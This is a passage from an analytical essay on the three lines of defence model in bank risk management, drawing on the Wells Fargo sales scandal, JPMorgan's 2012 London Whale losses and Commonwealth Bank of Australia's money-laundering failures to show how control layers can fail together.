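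Unlike pumps and other safety equipment, people in different lines also bargain with each other and have careers to consider. A compliance officer may let a minor breach pass to secure cooperation on a serious one, and an auditor may agree to soften a finding if the manager promises to fix the problem quickly. Either bargain can be reasonable, but the board then receives reports that the parties have partly settled between themselves. A risk officer who hopes to move to the trading side has a reason not to make enemies there, even if the head of trading has no formal power over her.

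People, unlike cables, can also notice a problem and adapt to it. The operators at Browns Ferry realised that their emergency systems were failing and found another way to cool the reactor. A capable second line can notice that a business unit is losing experienced staff and watch it more closely, as Arndorfer and Minto describe. Treating the lines as identical components with a fixed β would leave out this ability, as well as the bargaining.

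Layers of people also tend to depend on someone else to act. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* (Gregoire) treats the layers of physical protection around a reactor as not independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and someone still has to respond. A fence and a camera are of little use if the guards never come. Risk officers and auditors are often in the same position, since they can object and report but usually cannot stop a business on their own. If the same few executives receive all the warnings and ignore them, every line fails at once, including the lines that found the problem.

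## Wells Fargo: sales incentives that reached all three lines

Between January 2011 and March 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for misconduct in selling accounts and other products. Many had opened accounts that customers never asked for. Managers, risk officers and auditors all knew of the problem for years, but the bank kept the sales targets behind it until the autumn of 2016. Critics of the three lines model argue that rewards for sales can weaken the staff who check sales as well as those who make them, and this case is a good test of how much that argument explains.

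Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. Four of Wells Fargo's independent directors, helped by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, produced the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, later brought cases against individual executives. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) concerns two of them, both auditors.

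Neither investigator was neutral. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) complained that the directors had mostly ignored the board's part in the scandal. The shareholder adviser ISS had recommended votes against all four directors, according to *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). The OCC had supervised the bank while the misconduct went on.

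### Sales targets and fake accounts

The Community Bank was Wells Fargo's largest division and ran more than 6,000 branches. Carrie Tolstedt, its head from 2007, wanted the branches to sell more checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards every year. People in the division called the annual targets "50/50 plans", because its leaders expected only half the regions to reach them.

The bonuses for branch staff were modest. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 for the quarter, and one who made about 13 could earn $800. The consequences of missing the target could be much more serious than losing the bonus. Managers ranked staff and branches against each other every day, promoted the staff who sold the most and, after 2010, used sales in performance reviews. Witnesses told the directors' lawyers that some people lost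 their jobs for selling too little.

Some employees met their targets by opening accounts without permission, forging signatures or telling customers that one product came only with another. Others signed up relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. To discourage worthless accounts, the bank set quality thresholds, and bankers earned credit for some sales only if money went into the account. Some bankers then faked the deposit by moving a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, which the bank called simulated funding.

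Forensic consultants hired for the directors' investigation found that the share of new accounts with a real deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and resulting dismissals and resignations rose from 61 to 447. All three measures improved after the bank began to ease its targets in 2013. But that year the bank also started watching its staff more closely, and the *Los Angeles Times* published two articles about the practices in October and December, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the targets.

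In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle with the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Los Angeles City Attorney. Staff had opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Some of these were only suspected cases, including about 1.5 million deposit accounts that the bank's consultants identified from patterns in the data. By January 2025 the OCC put the bank's losses from the scandal at more than $3 billion.

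### The first line and its own risk officer

The bank had early warnings. In 2002 its investigators found that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had cheated in a sales promotion. In 2004 one investigator reported that cases of staff manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. By 2012 senior regional managers were telling Tolstedt's team that the targets led to low-quality accounts and misconduct, but her team thought the managers were bargaining for easier targets.

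John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in late 2013 that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for these offences, roughly 1% of its staff. He took this as evidence that the other 99% behaved properly, although the figure counted only the people the bank had caught.

The Community Bank had its own group risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson. In many banks her job would belong to the second line, but Wells Fargo counted it as part of the first. She reported directly to Tolstedt and had a weaker, "dotted-line" relationship with the central risk department. Wells Fargo's directors credit her with improving the systems that detected misconduct, but they also found that she kept bad news from leaving the division. In 2012, when the head of internal investigations wanted to warn senior executives about rising cases, she told him that his reporting made the problem sound "so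 much worse than it is".

The board's risk committee asked in May 2015 how many people the whole division had dismissed. The presentation it received mentioned 230 dismissals but gave no total. It left out the investigators' figures because Russ Anderson had disputed them. Tolstedt briefed the full board that October, and many directors thought she played down the problem. The board's audit committee first saw accurate annual figures in May 2016: 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015. The directors say they learned the five-year total of 5,300 only from the September settlements.

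### A chief risk officer who could only persuade

Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, led the second line and reported to Stumpf. He could raise concerns with the board but could not order the Community Bank to change anything. He depended largely on Russ Anderson for information about the division.

He noticed the danger early. In September 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told him that the sales targets were unrealistic. He asked Tolstedt's team to explain to the bank's management risk committee whether the targets produced poor-quality sales and high staff turnover. He and most of the committee found the presentation unsatisfactory. When he then spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers, Tolstedt phoned Stevens and told her not to talk to him again. In October he emailed Tolstedt's head of planning to suggest that branches might have revenue targets instead of product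 targets, adding that he was "just thinking out loud".

In early 2014, after the first newspaper article, Loughlin reported sales practices to the board as a significant risk. That April he was alarmed to learn how many people the division had dismissed the year before. But he came to believe that Tolstedt was making progress. In February 2015 his department lowered its rating of the risk from "high" to "medium", and he and the head of human resources advised the board against cutting executives' pay over sales practices. Three months later, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

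Other departments had some of the evidence. Human resources had records of the dismissals but never combined them, and its staff inside the Community Bank reported to that business. By about 2011, employment lawyers recognised that sales pressure caused many of the cases. Their department still treated the cases mainly as employees cheating to earn bonuses, and the resulting lawsuits cost little to settle.

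### Internal audit's missing branch audit

Internal audit formally had the independence that the Community Bank's risk officer lacked. David Julian, the chief auditor, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. Paul McLinko, who directed audits of the Community Bank, reported to Julian. From early 2013, both received internal reports of rising sales misconduct, and both saw the newspaper coverage that autumn.

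In 2013 the auditors examined the team that monitored sales conduct, and the OCC accepted this as adequate coverage for that year. But from 2014 to 2016 they completed no audit that tested for the misconduct in branches. They checked telephone and online sales instead. They had planned to include sales practices in a 2015 audit of account opening, but in October McLinko approved removing the subject. Julian testified that he did not find out until March 2016. In the meantime, the audit committee twice received reports that still described sales practices as a focus of the audit.

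The ratings that reached the board were reassuring. In April 2014, months after the newspaper articles, Julian presented an annual assessment that rated the Community Bank's risk management satisfactory. The assessments for the next two years also praised the division's controls and culture. In May 2015 he told the risk committee that his auditors had found nothing systemic. That October, his department rated the management of sales practices as needing improvement, but he did not pass this on. He reported a "weak" rating in May 2017, months after the bank had abolished the targets.

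McLinko wanted the Community Bank to see him as a partner more than an auditor. He promised Tolstedt and Russ Anderson that they would find no surprises in reports to board committees, told Russ Anderson about his meetings with the OCC and let her edit audit findings. The OCC cites the report on the 2013 audit, the same one it accepted as adequate, as evidence of these edits. So even when the third line did look at the problem, someone from the first line helped edit the report.

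### The OCC's cases against three executives

In January 2020 the OCC filed charges against several former executives, including Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Issues Notice of Charges Against Five Former Senior Wells Fargo Bank* lists the penalties the OCC first sought. An administrative law judge held a 38-day hearing in 2021 and early 2022, and recommended larger fines in December 2022. Michael Hsu, then the acting comptroller, adopted those amounts in January 2025. He also banned Russ Anderson from banking after finding, among other things, that she had failed to challenge the division's incentive scheme (OCC, 2025). Banking Dive notes that he rejected the ban the judge had recommended for Julian.

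| Executive | Fine sought in 2020 | Fine ordered in January 2025 | Fine after settlement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson, group risk officer | $5 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The two auditors denied wrongdoing. They argued that the OCC should have judged them by the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, which their experts testified they had met. Julian said he had used "business monitoring", in which auditors follow a unit's risk reports without testing its controls, and that this made sense while the controls were changing. The OCC replied that, by this reasoning, auditors might never test a process that kept changing.

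Both men also argued that they had escalated the problem properly and had no duty to keep telling the board what it already knew. This is hard to reconcile with the directors' account that management misled the board, and each side had an interest in its own version. The board had known since February 2014 that sales practices were a significant risk, but there is no sign that it knew either how many people the bank had dismissed or that nobody was auditing the branches.

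McLinko's expert testified that Julian was responsible for deciding what to tell the board, and that the managers below McLinko were responsible for planning and testing. The OCC objected that this would leave McLinko responsible for almost nothing. Davies and Zhivitskaya had warned that several layers of control can leave each layer less accountable. Judging by McLinko's defence, the same can happen within a single line.

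Julian and McLinko appealed to a federal court but settled in April 2025 for the amounts in the table (OCC, 2025). They also accepted orders to refrain from unsafe practices. In November Russ Anderson signed a consent order that essentially replaced the January one, according to Reg Report's *former wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025). American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* describes her settlement as the end of the agency's effort to hold the bank's executives to account.

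Because of the settlements, no appeal court ruled on the January findings. Much of the factual record comes from the auditors' own emails and testimony, and the smaller fines do not make it less reliable. The conclusion that they acted recklessly has less support, since it remains the judgement of the agency that brought the charges.

### Pay, deference and reporting lines

The sales targets explain the misconduct in the branches, but the bonuses attached to them seem to have mattered less than fear. Shearman & Sterling reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations. Those employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. The sample was not random, and people may admit to fear more readily than to greed, but the directors found that other evidence supported this conclusion.

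Pay explains much less about the second and third lines. The heads of risk, law, human resources and audit received annual bonuses and performance shares, which depend partly on company results. This gave them some stake in the bank's success, but its connection to the number of accounts sold was remote. In February 2017 the board cancelled the 2016 bonuses of eight executives, including these four, and cut their share awards, which together cost the eight about $32 million. The administrative law judge found that Julian and McLinko gained financially from their misconduct, but Hsu rejected that finding for lack of proof.

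People's pay also did not reliably predict who would speak up. Sales typically made up 20% to 25% of the requirements for a regional president's bonus, yet the regional leaders objected to the targets more openly than the auditors did. Lower targets would have been easier for them to meet, which gave them a selfish reason to object and gave Tolstedt's team a reason to dismiss their objections.

The second and third lines influenced the pay of the people they checked. Julian sat, without a vote, on a committee that recommended lower bonuses for executives who managed risk badly. In 2016 it recommended reducing Russ Anderson's pay by 4%, or $9,100, and rated the risk management of the Community Bank's executives as satisfactory. The OCC found no evidence that Julian had told the committee about the OCC's five formal criticisms, a consultant's critical findings or his own department's "needs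 improvement" rating, all of which he knew about. The small pay cut and satisfactory ratings, together with Loughlin's advice a year earlier, left the first line's leaders with little to lose from the misconduct below them. The second and third lines had therefore helped keep the harmful incentive in place, even though it was not their own.

Deference to a profitable division explains more of their behaviour. Wells Fargo told the heads of its businesses to run them "like you own it", and Stumpf once called Tolstedt the best banker in America. Loughlin told Stevens that the order not to speak to him was ridiculous, but he could not overrule it. McLinko's wish to be a partner also looks more like deference than a response to his bonus. Pay and deference are not fully separate, however, because Tolstedt owed much of her standing to years of strong results, which the bank credited partly to the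 sales targets.

Fragmented reporting explains how people who had no wish to please her could still fail. A lawyer who saw one dismissal at a time, or a personnel officer whose records nobody combined, could miss the pattern in good faith. But it cannot explain why Stumpf, who knew the total number of dismissals, found it reassuring.

A strong rival reading is that Wells Fargo never properly built a second line, so the case is more about a missing barrier than barriers that failed together. Until 2015, nobody in the central risk department was responsible for sales practices. As late as May 2016, the unit the department had created to oversee them admitted that it had "considerable work to do". Daisley and colleagues, who blame poor implementation for most of the model's failures, could fairly cite this part of the case as support.

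The rival reading does not explain the failure of internal audit, which had an established department, direct access to the board and detailed information about the misconduct. That failure was linked to the second line's, because both had let the Community Bank's leaders influence what the board heard. Tolstedt and Russ Anderson are therefore a more likely common cause than pay. They controlled most of what Loughlin learned about the division, and McLinko told them in advance what the auditors would report.

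### A veto on the sales targets

The bank abolished its sales targets in October 2016, which removed the main reason for the fake accounts but did not by itself make the three lines less dependent on each other. The Community Bank's leaders could still have hidden another problem in the same ways.

Sending the dismissal figures straight to the board would have helped, but probably not enough. The audit committee had accurate annual figures from May 2016, but the targets stayed in place until the public settlements in September. By then the board had discussed replacing Tolstedt, but it had not dealt with the cause.

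The most useful change would have been to put the Community Bank's risk staff under Loughlin and require his approval for the division's sales targets. Russ Anderson would no longer have answered to the person whose division she was assessing, and Loughlin could have used her staff to find out what was happening in the branches. He had doubts about the targets in 2012, a year before the newspaper articles, and could have acted on them if he'd had a veto.

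Even then he might have been overruled by Stumpf, who strongly supported the sales model, so he would also have needed the right to take a disagreement to the board. By late 2014 he believed the division was fixing the problem, so a veto would have been most useful in the first two years. The auditors would still have had to test account opening in the branches for themselves.

Wells Fargo later adopted the first part of this remedy. In 2016 it moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to the central department, with another 1,100 to follow in 2017. The group risk officers now report to the chief risk officer.

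## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss: controls fed by the traders' own figures

At JPMorgan, the largest American bank, a few traders in London set the prices from which the bank calculated their profits and losses. They therefore influenced the numbers themselves, whereas the executives who ran Wells Fargo's branches influenced what its risk officers and auditors reported. In 2012 the traders' portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The press nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his trades were so large.

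The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's staff had the bank's emails and recorded phone calls, but the London traders declined to be interviewed. The bank published its own management task force report in January 2013. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, doubted the report's independence because the task force wrote that its view of Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself.

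The bank later admitted wrongdoing and paid $200 million to settle one of several cases (Canellos, 2013, *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan*). US authorities charged two of Iksil's colleagues, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, with fraud but dropped the cases in 2017, so no court decided whether the traders had deliberately misstated prices. Iksil, who was not charged, has said he was carrying out a strategy his superiors had set.

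### The trade

The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. The traders mostly used index swaps, each of which covers a list of companies.

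The CIO had started the portfolio to protect against a weak economy, so at first it mainly bought this insurance. In late 2011 senior management told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure regulators use to decide how much capital a bank needs. Closing the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders instead sold a great deal of insurance on financially strong companies while keeping insurance they had bought on weaker ones. They expected gains on one side to roughly cover losses on the other, and the premiums they collected helped pay the premiums they owed.

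The two sides did not offset each other as the traders had hoped, so they added to the positions. The amount of debt the swaps covered, after netting, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. By then the traders held so much that they could not sell quickly without moving the market against themselves. Ina Drew, who headed the CIO, ordered them to stop trading on 23 March. The portfolio's reported losses for the first quarter were $719 million, and it lost another $4.4 billion in the second.

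### How the traders priced their own positions

The CIO valued these swaps using dealers' quotes because no exchange listed their exact value. Dealers quoted one price at which they would buy and a higher one at which they would sell, and the CIO had normally valued its positions at or near the midpoint. Grout, the most junior of the traders, entered the prices every day. The Senate investigators found that from late January 2012 he increasingly chose prices within the dealers' range that made the losses look smaller.

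Small pricing choices mattered because the positions were so big. On $50 billion of insurance with five years to run, a difference of one hundredth of a percentage point in the annual premium is worth about $25 million. Grout kept a spreadsheet that compared his prices with the midpoints, and by 16 March the gap had reached $432 million.

A valuation control group was supposed to catch this. It belonged to the CIO's finance staff, whose head, according to the trade magazine CFO, had only a "dotted-line" relationship with the bank's chief financial officer. At the end of each month the group compared the traders' prices with prices from outside sources and allowed a tolerance around each one. But the SEC, the US securities regulator, found the group "understaffed, insufficiently supervised" and unequipped for the portfolio's growth. SEC Actions' *This Week in Securities Litigation (Week ending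 September 20, 2013)* (2013) adds that the group's testing was subjective enough for the traders to influence.

The tolerances were themselves a weakness. If a trader picks the favourable end of the permitted range for every position, each price can pass the test while the total is badly wrong. The direction of the differences from the midpoint would have been a useful clue. If 20 prices were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the midpoint, all 20 would favour the bank about once in a million times. Real prices are related, so the odds would be less extreme, but a reviewer who added up the differences would still have had good reason to ask questions.

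In a special assessment in May, the bank's controller calculated that using midpoint prices would have increased the first-quarter loss by $512 million, to about $1.2 billion. She nevertheless accepted the traders' prices as consistent with industry practice. On 10 May the bank disclosed a further loss of about $2 billion and stated that its disclosure controls were effective. In July, after recorded calls had raised doubts about whether the traders had priced the positions in good faith, it withdrew its first-quarter results and cut the reported profit by $459 million after tax.

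Her assessment suggests that missing information was not the whole problem. She had the midpoints and the size of the gap, but she still deferred to the traders' judgement about where in the range a fair price lay.

### The new value-at-risk model

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so a one-day VaR of $100 million meant that losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR does not measure how far losses would exceed that amount on those days.

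To calculate VaR, the bank applied each day's market movements from the past year to its current holdings, ranked the resulting gains and losses, and found the loss that only the worst 5% of days exceeded. The result depends mainly on the holdings and the measured size of past movements, so it would have changed little if Grout had shaded that day's prices. An accurate VaR figure could therefore have served as a separate check on his prices.

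In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit as well. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit. The CIO was already preparing a new VaR model. When it came into use at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the traders had not reduced their positions.

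A mathematician in the CIO's London office had built the model. The bank's task force found that he had never developed a VaR model before, and that staff had to run this one by copying figures by hand from one Excel spreadsheet to another. The Model Review Group, the bank's central team for approving models, noticed the manual process but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate it, which the CIO never did. The reviewers asked for only limited testing against past results, and the task force thought pressure to finish quickly may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

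One error was in how the spreadsheet calculated changes in default rates. The mathematician had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved each change it affected. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%. The task force concluded that the error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not establish when it entered the spreadsheet, so it may not explain the whole fall on the first day.

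Unlike the valuation control group, the Model Review Group was outside the CIO, and it had the power to refuse the new model. But it judged the model largely on tests and descriptions that the CIO supplied. Running the old and new models side by side, and asking why the same positions now looked half as risky, would have been a much better check. When the bank went back to the old method in May, its figure for the CIO's average VaR in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

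### What management and the regulator heard

Reporters revealed the trades on 6 April. Senior managers asked the CIO for an explanation, and the London team estimated that the second-quarter result would be between a loss of $150 million and a gain of $250 million. On 10 April the CIO reported a loss of $6 million for the day, then changed the figure to $400 million an hour and a half later, after an argument between two of its officials. Three days later Dimon told investors that the matter was a "tempest in a teapot".

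Dimon, the chief financial officer and the board had different responsibilities, but they all relied on the same few people in London for their view of the likely losses. The task force found that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", as quoted in *CFO*. In JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), management described the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation as poor, and conceded that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio.

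Senior managers also failed to pass on facts they already had. According to the SEC, they learned from several internal reviews, carried out from late April, that the valuation control group was "insufficiently independent from the traders it was supposed to police". They did not tell the board's audit committee in time, which left it "in the dark", as the SEC's enforcement chief put it in a statement that CFO published.

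The OCC supervised JPMorgan as well as Wells Fargo, and the Senate investigators criticised both JPMorgan and the agency. The bank had left the CIO's results out of some of its regular reports to the OCC. But the OCC received notice in January of the VaR breaches and of a coming model that would sharply reduce the CIO's VaR, and it did not follow up. In April, after the press reports, it accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed.

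### Why more reviewers would have added little

A manager who distrusts a figure may ask several people to check it. How much that helps depends on where they start. Suppose the true first-quarter loss was $1,231 million, which is the reported $719 million plus the $512 million gap. Each reviewer begins with the traders' prices and then makes an honest error of his own, typically about $100 million in either direction. Write *b* for the error in the starting figure, *s* for the typical size of a reviewer's own error and *n* for the number of reviewers. If the reviewers' own errors are independent, the typical error of their average is

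√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

| Reviewers | Starting point | Typical spread around their average figure | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traders' prices | $100 million | $522 million |
| 4 | Traders' prices | $50 million | $514 million |
| 100 | Traders' prices | $10 million | $512 million |
| 1, half as precise | Outside prices | $200 million | $200 million |

The third column gives the random variation in the average, which shrinks as reviewers are added because their own mistakes cancel out, but the error they inherited remains. A board that saw 100 reviewers settle on a loss of about $719 million would be very confident in a figure that was wrong by more than $500 million. A single reviewer with outside prices, even a less careful one, would get much closer to the true loss.

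In practice the reviewers' starting points lie between these extremes. The valuation control group had some outside quotes, and the Model Review Group could have demanded more data. A reviewer can sometimes reduce *b* just by refusing to accept the first figure offered. Zhivitskaya's informant at the insurer described the general problem, that risk managers see only what the first line shows them. Outside evaluators of AI models face a version of it when they depend on a laboratory for access.

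### Warnings from trading partners, auditors and a second risk measure

The banks on the other side of the swaps valued them too. When a swap loses value, the losing party usually has to hand over collateral, so both sides have a reason to calculate the amount carefully. In the spring of 2012 several of these banks complained that the CIO's prices were too favourable to JPMorgan, and the disputed amounts reached $690 million in April.

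Trading partners are biased too, since a higher valuation gets them more collateral, but their bias runs opposite to the traders', which makes their figures a useful check. JPMorgan also had an internal source in its investment bank, which held some of the same kinds of swaps and valued them close to the midpoint.

The disputes eventually drew attention from outside the CIO. In May Ashley Bacon, the bank's deputy chief risk officer, told the CIO to value its swaps as the investment bank did, using midpoints from an independent pricing service. The disputes then stopped. By that time the complaints had been accumulating for weeks, and the bank had already released first-quarter accounts that used the traders' prices.

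Internal audit found part of the problem without help from the trading partners. On 30 March it rated the controls on the CIO's credit trading in London as needing improvement. The auditors criticised the valuation control group for not documenting its tolerances or applying them consistently, and for not setting money aside for the difficulty of selling very large positions. They also found models in use that the Model Review Group had not reviewed. These weaknesses had let the losses stay hidden. But, as with UBS's mortgage desk, the third line saw something important too late to help much. The report appeared a week after Drew had stopped the trading and a day before the quarter closed, and it did not lead anyone to correct the quarter's prices.

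Another warning came from the comprehensive risk measure, which regulators require for portfolios of this kind and which estimates an extreme loss over a whole year. In early 2012 it showed that the CIO's swaps could lose about $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk manager, dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck, because the measure describes a very unlikely bad year and does not forecast the actual result. Weiland may have had technical grounds to doubt a number so much larger than the VaR. Even so, the wide gap between two measures of the same portfolio was a reason to investigate, and if he had done so, the flawed VaR model might have come to light much earlier.

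### The breached limits

The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. One measure tracked how much the portfolio would gain or lose if insurance premiums rose by one hundredth of a percentage point. It exceeded its limit by 100% in January, by 270% in early February and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Risk staff reported these breaches, and managers granted exceptions, raised the limits or waited for a new measure.

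The traders' prices cannot explain that response. The breaches began in January, before the prices had moved far from the midpoints, and the measures that gave the clearest warnings relied mainly on the size of the positions, which the bank knew. Iksil told Martin-Artajo in late January that the positions were becoming frighteningly large. Managers could also act without accurate prices. On 23 March, Drew ordered the trading to stop after learning how much the traders had bought, while the reported losses were still far too low.

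The CIO's risk managers justified their patience by saying that some of the limits were old and covered the whole office instead of this portfolio. They also said that a measure that adds together premiums on strong and weak companies can exaggerate the risk when the two partly offset each other. These points could justify replacing a limit, but they were a poor reason to let the positions triple while the replacement was still under discussion. The second point also depended on the traders' own theory of the trade, which was that the two sides would offset each other.

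Shared information and unwillingness to act therefore reinforced each other, but had different effects. Unwillingness to enforce the limits probably accounts for more of the $6.2 billion, because most of the later loss came from positions the traders had already built by 23 March. The false prices mainly explain why executives, investors and the OCC misjudged the losses until May. They may also have added to the loss itself, because some of the heaviest buying took place in March and accurate prices in February might have persuaded Drew to stop it sooner.

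The problems needed different remedies. Comparing the traders' figures with outside prices, both for each position and in total, would have exposed the gap that Grout was recording in his spreadsheet. To stop the positions from growing, the bank needed a limit that only someone outside the CIO could lift, and that person would have had to ask what had changed in the portfolio before accepting a change in the model. Bacon's order in May brought in outside prices, but by then the bank faced months of losses as it exited the trade.

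## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a culture shared by every line

Between 2013 and 2016, internal auditors at Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, reported three times that its controls against money laundering were seriously weak. Managers were slow to fix them, and in August 2017 the country's financial-crime agency, AUSTRAC, took the bank to court. People in every line had accurate warnings and did too little about them, whereas much of the harm at Wells Fargo came from sales targets and at JPMorgan from traders' own figures. In the report of the official inquiry that followed, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) blamed a culture that ran through the whole bank.

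### The deposit machines and the late reports

In 2012 the bank introduced "intelligent deposit machines", which let people deposit cash anonymously. Each machine took up to 200 notes, or A$20,000, at a time, according to ifa's *Commonwealth Bank to pay $700m AUSTRAC penalty* (2018). Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC. Yun writes in *CBA to pay $700m fine for ‘egregious’ conduct* that Commonwealth Bank filed 53,506 of these reports late from November 2012 to September 2015.

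AUSTRAC also alleged that the bank had not assessed the machines' money-laundering risk before introducing them and had taken no steps to do so until mid-2015. It said the bank had failed for three years to monitor transactions on 778,370 accounts as its own rules required.

In June 2018 the bank admitted 53,749 breaches of the law and agreed to pay A$700 million. AUSTRAC said this would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history if the Federal Court approved it. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$125 million of the penalty to the late reports. It puts the cash involved at about A$625 million and says customers were laundering at least A$17.5 million of it.

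### How the inquiry worked

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced the inquiry a few weeks after AUSTRAC sued. The three-member panel and its staff read the minutes and papers of the board, its committees and the Executive Committee, the bank's most senior management group. They interviewed directors and employees at several levels, held focus groups, surveyed staff and studied a few episodes closely. They concentrated on the previous five years and did not try to reconstruct each scandal in detail.

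The panel began its investigation in October 2017, so the people it questioned already knew the outcome. APRA had supervised the bank throughout the period and supplied much of the inquiry's staff. The rest came from Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that in a 2015 note had blamed the model's failures on the firms that used it. For these reasons, emails and minutes from the time are better evidence than what executives later told the panel about their own complacency.

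Laker and colleagues describe four related traits. The bank was complacent, because years of high profits had persuaded its people that it was well run and careful about risk. It was reactive, often dealing with known problems only after a regulator or journalist took an interest. It was insular and slow to learn from mistakes. It was also collegial, a strength the panel thought had gone too far, because colleagues who trusted each other's intentions seldom challenged each other's work. The panel called the result "chronic ease", in contrast to the "chronic unease" that safety specialists try to maintain in industries such as nuclear power.

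### The same habits in each line

Managers in the first line often blamed delays on the bank's size and complexity. In November 2016 a management committee considered whether anyone should lose pay over the late reports. It struggled to establish who had been responsible, partly because the executives who oversaw the machines' design had left. Three months earlier, a senior business leader had objected by email to punishing staff for a bad audit "when audit is one of our lines of defence" and nothing had gone wrong. The leader wanted to hold only a second-line official accountable. The email is a rare written example of the weakened accountability that Davies and Zhivitskaya had warned about.

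In the second line, complacency showed as attention to procedure. The bank's guide to managing operational risk ran to 119 pages, and until August 2017 one of its main measures was how many incidents staff failed to record within five business days. The compliance department was understaffed, and in some businesses risk staff were doing the first line's work, which left them less time to challenge it. Some of them told the panel that seeking consensus had also reduced challenge. The central risk department did not rate money laundering as the bank's top operational risk until November 2016, three years after the first critical audit.

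Internal audit was much more willing to deliver bad news, but it shared the general optimism. In 2015 the chief executive asked the risk and audit functions whether any serious risk needed more money. They replied in a joint paper that no additional initiative was "critical in the current environment". The board therefore received a single opinion from the second and third lines, when it might have had two. The paper did list money laundering among the areas where more work might give greater comfort. It also disclosed that staff had reviewed only 3.4% of about 886,000 customer complaints for signs of wider problems. The board left the budget unchanged. In the same year, the auditors gave the money-laundering controls their worst rating for the second time.

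The board's audit committee described its own approach as having a "light hand on the tiller". Its members relied on a summary from the auditors. They did not routinely receive the most critical audit reports and, apart from the chair, seldom asked for them. They also did not regularly question the managers responsible for the problems or track how often those managers postponed a deadline. Directors and senior managers nevertheless described the committee to the panel as "slick" and "world class".

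The chairs of the audit and risk committees sat on each other's committees, which was meant to keep both informed. But when the audit committee discussed the second money-laundering report in August 2015, it did not formally refer the matter to the risk committee. Members who served only on the risk committee could not remember receiving any of the critical reports on the subject. The risk committee's chair worked so closely with the chief risk officer that some participants felt the real meeting had already taken place.

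Collegiality had its clearest effect on the Executive Committee. Several heads of businesses worried about money-laundering controls between 2014 and 2016, and some raised this with the risk department or acted within their own units. But members tended not to comment on each other's areas, and the committee did not respond collectively until March 2016.

A shared culture can be a common cause of failure even when the lines have separate bosses, budgets and information. Almost 80% of the senior leaders the panel interviewed mentioned good intentions. A branch executive, risk officer or director who believes that colleagues are able and well-meaning will assume those colleagues are dealing with a known problem.

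### Detection without response

The history of the money-laundering controls shows how much the bank knew, and when.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The bank introduces the deposit machines |
| 2013 | Internal audit gives the controls a "Red" rating, its worst |
| December 2014 | Auditors find that managers closed four of five issues without fully dealing with the risk |
| 2015 | Second Red report, which notes a lack of progress because nobody owns the process |
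| March 2016 | The Executive Committee makes its first collective response |
| September 2016 | Third Red report, which notes that significant issues from 2013 and 2015 remain |
| August 2017 | AUSTRAC sues |

A detection failure occurs when nobody finds a problem, and a response failure occurs when somebody finds it but the organisation leaves it in place. The calculations for the bank with the savings deposit assumed that a product was stopped once any line caught it, but at Commonwealth Bank the auditors could only report problems, and others had to act on them.

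Write *d* for the probability that at least one line detects a weakness, and *r* for the probability that managers fix it in time once they know. The probability that the weakness remains is

1 − *d* × *r*.

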